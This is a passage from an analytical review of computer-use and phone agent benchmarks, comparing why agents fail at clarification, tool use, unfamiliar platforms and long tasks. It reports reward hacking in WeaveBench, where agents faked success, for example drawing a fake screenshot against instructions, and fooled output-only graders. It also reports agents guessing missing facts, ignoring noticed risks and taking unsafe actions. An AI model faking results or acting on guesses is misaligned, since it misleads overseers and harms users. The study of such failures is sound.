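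Kong and colleagues describe the failure in two ways. In the main text, the few figures that matter are hard to find in the document, and the agent extracts the wrong ones. In an appendix, the reply is too long for the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The first seems more likely to me for a frontier model, since 20,000 tokens fits well within its context window, but a small model with a tight limit could run out of room. They don't name the model that failed. Either way, a tool that returned only the requested table would help.

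Clarification tasks don't have this problem, because the simulated user usually replies in a sentence or two. An agent that asks for Kevin's address does not have to search 20,000 tokens of text to find it.

### Agents that mix screen, commands and tools

PhoneHarness is one of two benchmarks from June 2026 that show where stronger agents now fail. In its 124 scored phone tasks, the agent must choose whether to use the screen, text commands, external tools or a mixture. The benchmark's own harness defaults to commands and tools wherever they are reliable, and passes small jobs on the screen to a separate model. It completed 75.0% of the tasks, 12.9 percentage points more than the best alternative. Two of the three alternatives were single models without this harness, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of choosing well between tools and screen from the benefit of having tools at all.

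*PhoneHarness* also lists where a mixed run can go wrong. The agent may pick the wrong tool or pass it the wrong argument, as Qwen3-VL did. It may give the model that handles the screen too vague a description of the job, or do every other step correctly but never check whether the email went out.

WeaveBench is harder. No model that Li and colleagues tested with only the screen or only the command line solved more than 3.5% of the tasks. With both, in the OpenClaw runtime, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 35.1% and GPT-5.5 solved 33.3%. The specialised GUI-Owl-1.5-32B solved none, and an 8B reasoning version of Qwen3-VL solved one. Qwen3.5-397B also solved only one, although it had completed more than half of MobileWorld's clarification tasks.

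GPT-5.5 solved 10.5% of the tool-use tasks on its lowest reasoning setting and 33.3% on its highest. More reasoning does not reliably help models admit that information is missing, which is one sign that the two kinds of task depend on different things.

Li and colleagues sorted 1,735 failed WeaveBench runs from the three strongest models by cause. Misreading the screen caused under 4% of the failures, and trouble with tools and execution caused about a tenth. In 30.4%, the agent lost control of a long task, often by stopping too early. The largest group, 35.2%, was what they call reward hacking, in which the agent produces something that looks like success without doing the work.

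In a common form of this, an agent that had to supply a screenshot of a program's window as evidence got stuck and drew a fake one with code. The instructions had forbidden this and allowed the agent to mark an item as skipped instead. A grader given only the final files would have passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks, 20 points more than the grader that was also given the record of each run. A judge model produced the verdicts, and people checked a sample of them. The group also includes cases in which an agent merely used the command line where the task required the screen.

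These fakes are more like the invented home town than a misspelt tool name. In both cases, the agent lacks something it needs and makes up a substitute when it could have reported that it was missing. Among strong models, part of the trouble with tools therefore seems to come from the same disposition that keeps agents from asking questions, though it takes a different form.

### What each explanation predicts

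The four explanations for low clarification scores make different predictions about tool use:

| Explanation | Prediction for tool use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Qwen3-VL solves about as many tool-use tasks as its GUI-only score implies | It solved 3 where one would expect about 13 |
| End-to-end design | A single model gets little from tools | Five of six end-to-end models gained at least 3 points in OSWorld-MCP |
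| Missing training | Calls are rare or badly formed until the model practises them | They were frequent but badly formed, and practice helped |
| Disposition to act | Calls are frequent, and agents guess what they don't know | Calls were frequent, and some agents guessed |

The first result is less decisive than it looks. If tool-use tasks were exactly as hard as GUI-only ones, the chance of scoring as low as the models did would be about 3% for the 8B model, 6% for the 32B and 13% for the 235B, assuming 37 tool-use tasks per model, as the published percentages suggest. Together with the failed calls, this is fairly good evidence of a problem with tools. But correct calls would have added only about ten successes across all three models, because most runs would still have failed in the GUI.

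Except in models with no action for calling tools, the end-to-end design is the weakest explanation for tool-use failures. Agent-S2.5 shows that a second model can greatly help a model that clicks poorly, such as o3, but the second model doesn't help with naming a tool or filling in its arguments.

Too little practice with these tools in this format best explains the malformed calls. Qwen3-VL had evidently learned that it should call tools. After Zhou and colleagues' training, its largest version did almost as well on tool-use tasks (37.5%) as on GUI-only ones (39.7%). The frameworks show a similar pattern, with tool-use scores ranging from 7 points below their GUI-only scores to 2 points above. Once an agent can write a valid call, its success on tool-use tasks seems to depend mostly on the same general skill as its success on GUI-only tasks.

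The Gemini framework scored 31 points lower on clarification tasks than on GUI-only tasks, but only 7 points lower on tool-use tasks. It made the most tool calls of the three frameworks and asked the fewest questions. A tendency to act would produce this pattern. It would also explain why Qwen3-VL calls tools readily, but not why it gets the tool names wrong.

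## Whether agents fail in the same way under other unfamiliar conditions

An agent that never asks for Kevin's address may lack one skill, or it may do badly on any task unlike those it was trained on. MobileWorld can't separate these explanations because its clarification tasks differ from AndroidWorld's tasks in apps, length and required actions at once. Other researchers have changed fewer things at a time. Agents did badly in most of those tests too, but in different ways and apparently for different reasons.

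### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

A phone agent may meet a new platform, such as an iPhone after practice on Android. It may get a longer task, or a familiar task with a changed interface, for example a pop-up that covers the "Send" button. Or it may need a new kind of action, such as asking a question. The four explanations for the MobileWorld scores make different predictions for each:

| Explanation | New platform | Longer task | Changed interface | New kind of action |
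|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Part of the drop comes from the harness and its action format | Small errors add up | Little drop, since task and checks stay the same | Many runs fail before the action is needed |
| End-to-end design | Single models miss more buttons than frameworks | Single models lose the thread sooner | Single models suffer more when buttons move | Single models rarely use it |
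| Missing training | Scores follow the amount of practice on each platform | Scores fall beyond the practised length | Practice with interruptions removes the drop | Rare or malformed until practised |
| Disposition to act | No particular drop | More gaps, so more guesses | The agent pushes on and takes more risks | Agents call tools but don't ask |

### The same models on six platforms

Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, gave nine models 300 tasks: 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that involve both a desktop computer and an Android phone. The models worked from screenshots, and a program checked the final state of the apps. The tasks are long, taking people an average of 67.5 steps. These are the success rates in per cent for people and five of the models:

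| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 68.8 | 50.0 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 45.8 | 25.0 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
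| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 25.0 |

Claude, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini all score higher than people on Linux, but the best model scores 25.6 points below people on macOS and 33.5 points below them on iOS. People's scores vary by only 7 points across the six single platforms, while Gemini's vary by 77.

The action format may explain part of the iOS result, because models had to write iOS actions in a format specific to the benchmark, whereas on Android they wrote standard device commands. Gemini also scored 56 points lower on macOS than on Linux, but the format can't explain that gap, because the prompts for those two platforms are almost identical and require the same kind of mouse and keyboard code. The macOS tasks were different from the Linux ones, but they were probably not harder in general, since people did slightly better on them.

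A lack of training fits this pattern best, though this is an inference, since Shen and colleagues had no access to the models' training records. Researchers have long had free test environments for Linux and Android that they can copy and reset, so an agent can easily practise thousands of tasks. The macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. The end-to-end design can't account for the differences between platforms, because each model had the same design on all of them.

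### Transfers and bookings made twice

In OpenBank, a simulated bank that Shen and colleagues built for the benchmark, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In their travel app, OpenTrip, an agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. The apps record every transaction, so the checking program can detect the second transfer. A program that checked only for a correct transfer would have passed the run.

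Asking the user would not have prevented these mistakes, because the agents had the information they needed but lost track of what they had done. The agent that started renaming a folder of files a second time on MobileWorld also lost track of what it had done.

The harness may have contributed. By default, it gives the model the current screenshot and only the three most recent steps. An agent that pays a bill at step 20 may therefore have no record of the payment at step 30, unless the screen still shows it. Shen and colleagues don't report results with a longer history. The leading models did very well on Linux, apparently under the same limit, so a short history doesn't always cause failure.

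Other common errors were clicking a neighbouring button, leaving a document unsaved and acting before an app had loaded. The benchmark's action lists don't include asking the user a question, so its scores don't show how well agents seek clarification.

### Tasks that take a person more than an hour

The 108 desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, collecting receipts from email and a bank account, and finding employee details in an old report. An email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent works.

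Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Full completion means passing all of them, while partial credit is the average share of the points earned. These are some of the results at the launch in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps:

| Model | Full completion (%) | Partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5 | 49.3 |
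| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 |

Opus 4.8 solves 83.5% of a revised version of the original OSWorld but 20.6% of the newer benchmark. The newer benchmark requires far more for a success, which partly explains the drop, and the model still earns over half the available points. Two models can also rank differently depending on the measure. GPT-5.5 earns slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks.

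Small, independent slips don't explain these numbers well. If Opus 4.8 had a 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, its chance of passing all of them in a typical task would be

$$0.548^{27.25} \approx 0.00000008$$

It actually passes them all in about a fifth of the tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, so that it finishes some tasks completely and misses large parts of others. (The calculation ignores the different weights of the checkpoints.)

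The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents, meaning that five models earned less than 30% partial credit on average. One cause is that the loop of taking a screenshot, reasoning about it and clicking is too slow. In a travel-booking task, the agent correctly tries to close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but by the time it clicks where the screenshot showed the close button, the button has moved.

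The models in the table are older than the leading models in OS-Omni, so current agents may do better. Comparing later entries with the launch scores requires care. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets its agent run shell commands directly as well as use the screen, whereas the main launch agents typically had only screen actions. It also uses a different model as the simulated user, which could change the answers the agent gets to its questions.

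### Questions inside long tasks

Six of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* test whether an agent asks a simulated user for clarification when information is missing or contradictory. Opus 4.7 scored 52.0% partial credit on these tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 43.1%, compared with about 49% for each model on the whole benchmark.

Neither score suggests a collapse in performance, but six tasks is a small sample. An agent can also earn partial credit for steps that don't require asking the user anything, so these scores don't show how often the models asked. In a visa task with missing financial evidence, weaker runs submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the evidence. *OSWorld 2.0* lists guessing instead of asking among the recurring failures.

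The researchers read the records of three models' runs to find out what caused failures. They labelled each challenge in a run as handled, blocked or untested. Untested challenges include those that a run failed before reaching. MobileWorld's scores do not distinguish between these cases.

Some agents also ignored problems they had noticed. One saw that only 398 MB of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. The agent could have stopped or asked, so the case supports the view that agents are disposed to act.

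### The same task with a changed interface

The cleanest evidence comes from tests that keep the task and change only the interface. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, added one interruption, such as a dialog box or a notification, to each of 300 OSWorld tasks. The agent could always recover from it in a few actions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, ran 207 web and phone tasks with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. Their agents were seven existing frameworks, not necessarily with a separate executor. Success rates are in per cent:

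| Agent | Change | Normal | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, end to end | One interruption | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Mixed disturbances | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| WebVoyager | Mixed disturbances | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Mixed disturbances | 40.0 | 25.7 |
| AppAgent | Mixed disturbances | 40.0 | 8.6 |

UI-TARS, a small end-to-end model, solved 61 tasks instead of 68. This drop is small, but the drop in success per attempt may be larger, because a task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. An interruption that cut an agent's chance of success per attempt from 40% to 20% would lower this score only from 98% to 83%. RealGUINoise counts the best of three attempts, so it has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

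Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each solved 14 of 35 phone tasks under normal conditions, but with disturbances one solved 9 and the other 3. Because both ran on GPT-5.5, the software around the model can explain this difference but the model itself can't. A gap of six tasks is still weak evidence for ranking the two agents.

Timing disturbances, such as delays and incoming calls, reduced success by 35.3% relative to the normal score, while purely visual ones reduced it by 16.0%. Success fell to zero on the phone tasks affected by incoming calls and notification banners. Agents had only ten steps, so closing a pop-up used a noticeable share of them, but people completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within the same limit.

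Agents also behaved less safely. AppAgent avoided unsafe actions in all of its normal runs but in only 54.3% of the disturbed ones. An agent inclined to keep going might well take such risks, but so might one that misread the screen, and Wu and colleagues don't separate these two explanations.

The end-to-end design again does not explain the results well. Three agents that click by coordinates, as end-to-end agents do, lost relatively little performance under visual disturbances, while several that choose from a list of screen elements lost more. The frameworks differ in many other ways, so Wu and colleagues treat this pattern as exploratory.

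### What practice with interruptions adds

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether practice helps. They searched for successful runs on 86 tasks that UI-TARS could already solve occasionally, and fine-tuned it on them. Some versions of the training included interruptions and others did not:

| Training | Tasks solved without interruptions (of 300) | Tasks solved with interruptions (of 300) |
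|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68 | 61 |
| On undisturbed runs | 91 | 85 |
| On runs with interruptions | 87 | 87 |

Practice with interruptions removed the drop, as expected if missing training caused it. But practice without interruptions helped almost as much, so most of the gain seems to come from greater skill at the tasks. After practice without interruptions, the model solved 12 more of the 86 practised tasks and 11 more of the 214 others. Some of the skill therefore transferred, though the model still solved only 16 of those 214.

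Training with interruptions had a clearer effect on whether the model declined requests. On requests that it should decline, the model trained on undisturbed runs scored 1.9% and the one trained with interruptions scored 16.7%. Lv and colleagues' tool-using models likewise almost stopped declining requests after training in an environment where everything worked. Both results suggest that training only on runs where nothing goes wrong teaches a model to continue even when it should decline.

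### Changes as small as a colour theme

Even without an interruption, an app's look and content can affect whether an agent succeeds. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps and varied their colours, fonts, language and text. The 15 tasks were easy, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Kimi-VL succeeded in 63% of runs in one version of the apps and 4% in another. UI-TARS did worse with a dark theme, and the German version helped some models and hurt others.

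When the page contained misleading text, several agents also more often output actions that didn't exist, such as `remove_item`, or left out part of a coordinate. Qwen3-VL's wrong tool names on MobileWorld look much like these errors, so a malformed call may come from a confusing situation as well as from an unfamiliar tool.

These models date from 2025, and some of the text was deliberately hostile. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also notes that the apps lack the full depth of real ones. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that such tests are also limited because they mostly use artificial or temporary changes. A real user's phone differs permanently, because it accumulates that person's messages and contacts and reflects their habits.

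### New tasks behind a familiar screen

One study found much better transfer. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, entered the same computer-use agent, running on Gemini Flash models, in four computer vision competitions without tuning it for any of them. They built a separate program for each competition, which the agent operated with mouse and keyboard.

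| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scene to use, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Find a place in a building by talking to a guide | 3rd | 65.3 | not stated |
| VLNVerse | Walk to a described place in a 3D scene | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

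(The scores use a different measure in each competition.)

The results are strong evidence that a general agent can do unfamiliar tasks with software it has never seen, but weaker evidence of skill at vision, because the programs did part of the work. In the two marking tasks, the agent clicked on a target and specialised models inside the program drew its outline. One of these models had been specially trained on the dataset that the competition used. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report how well the specialised models would have done with a simpler way of choosing where to click, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed.

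The researchers also adapted each new task to the agent, so that it still looked at a screen and clicked, which it had surely practised. OS-Omni and MobileWorld don't adapt their tasks in this way.

DialNav is the closest of the four to a clarification task, since the agent has to describe what it sees and ask the guide for directions. It evidently did this well enough to come third. But the program displays a message panel and the task is built around conversation, so the agent doesn't have to notice that a question is needed. MeViSv2-Text similarly provides a "no target" button. The agent recognised a missing target in 88.9% of such cases, better than a rival that drew more accurate outlines. Agents may ask or decline much more readily when the screen presents this as a normal option.

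In a smaller experiment in the same study, Aggarwal and Welleck tested a new kind of action by training an ordinary 9-billion-parameter vision-language model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks for a pair of simulated robot arms. The model wrote the arms' movements as text and succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a specialised robot model trained on the same demonstrations. The general model needed training but no change to its architecture, which was also true of MAI-UI when it learned to ask questions.

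### How well one score predicts another

MobileWorld's low scores partly reflect general brittleness. Models that do well in familiar conditions also score much lower on new platforms and longer tasks, even when they don't need to ask a question. But brittleness doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL doesn't ask questions in the clarification tasks, because an agent facing a new platform or a pop-up still clicks and types, only less successfully.

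Across a wide range of models, scores on one kind of task predict scores on others. The rank correlation between the Linux and iOS scores of the nine models in OS-Omni is about 0.8, mostly because the strongest models lead on both platforms and the weakest fail on both. Qwen 3.8 9B, for example, solved none of the 300 tasks, so it can be expected to do badly when an address is missing, even without a separate test.

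The prediction fails among the leading models. Gemini ranks first on Linux, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude, but the order is reversed on iOS. The Linux scores are too close to rank the models with confidence, but on iOS Claude solved 20 of 48 tasks and Gemini only 9. The five general models that MobileWorld ran end to end showed a similar mismatch between GUI-only and clarification scores.

Models in the middle can be even harder to predict. GLM-5.3 solved 33 of 48 tasks on Linux but 4 of 48 on Android. Kimi K3 scored 74.4% on MobileWorld's GUI-only tasks, which also run on Android, but 16.7% on OS-Omni's Android tasks. The two benchmarks use different apps and action formats, and either difference could explain much of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.3% of the same OS-Omni tasks in the same format, so most of those tasks can be solved.
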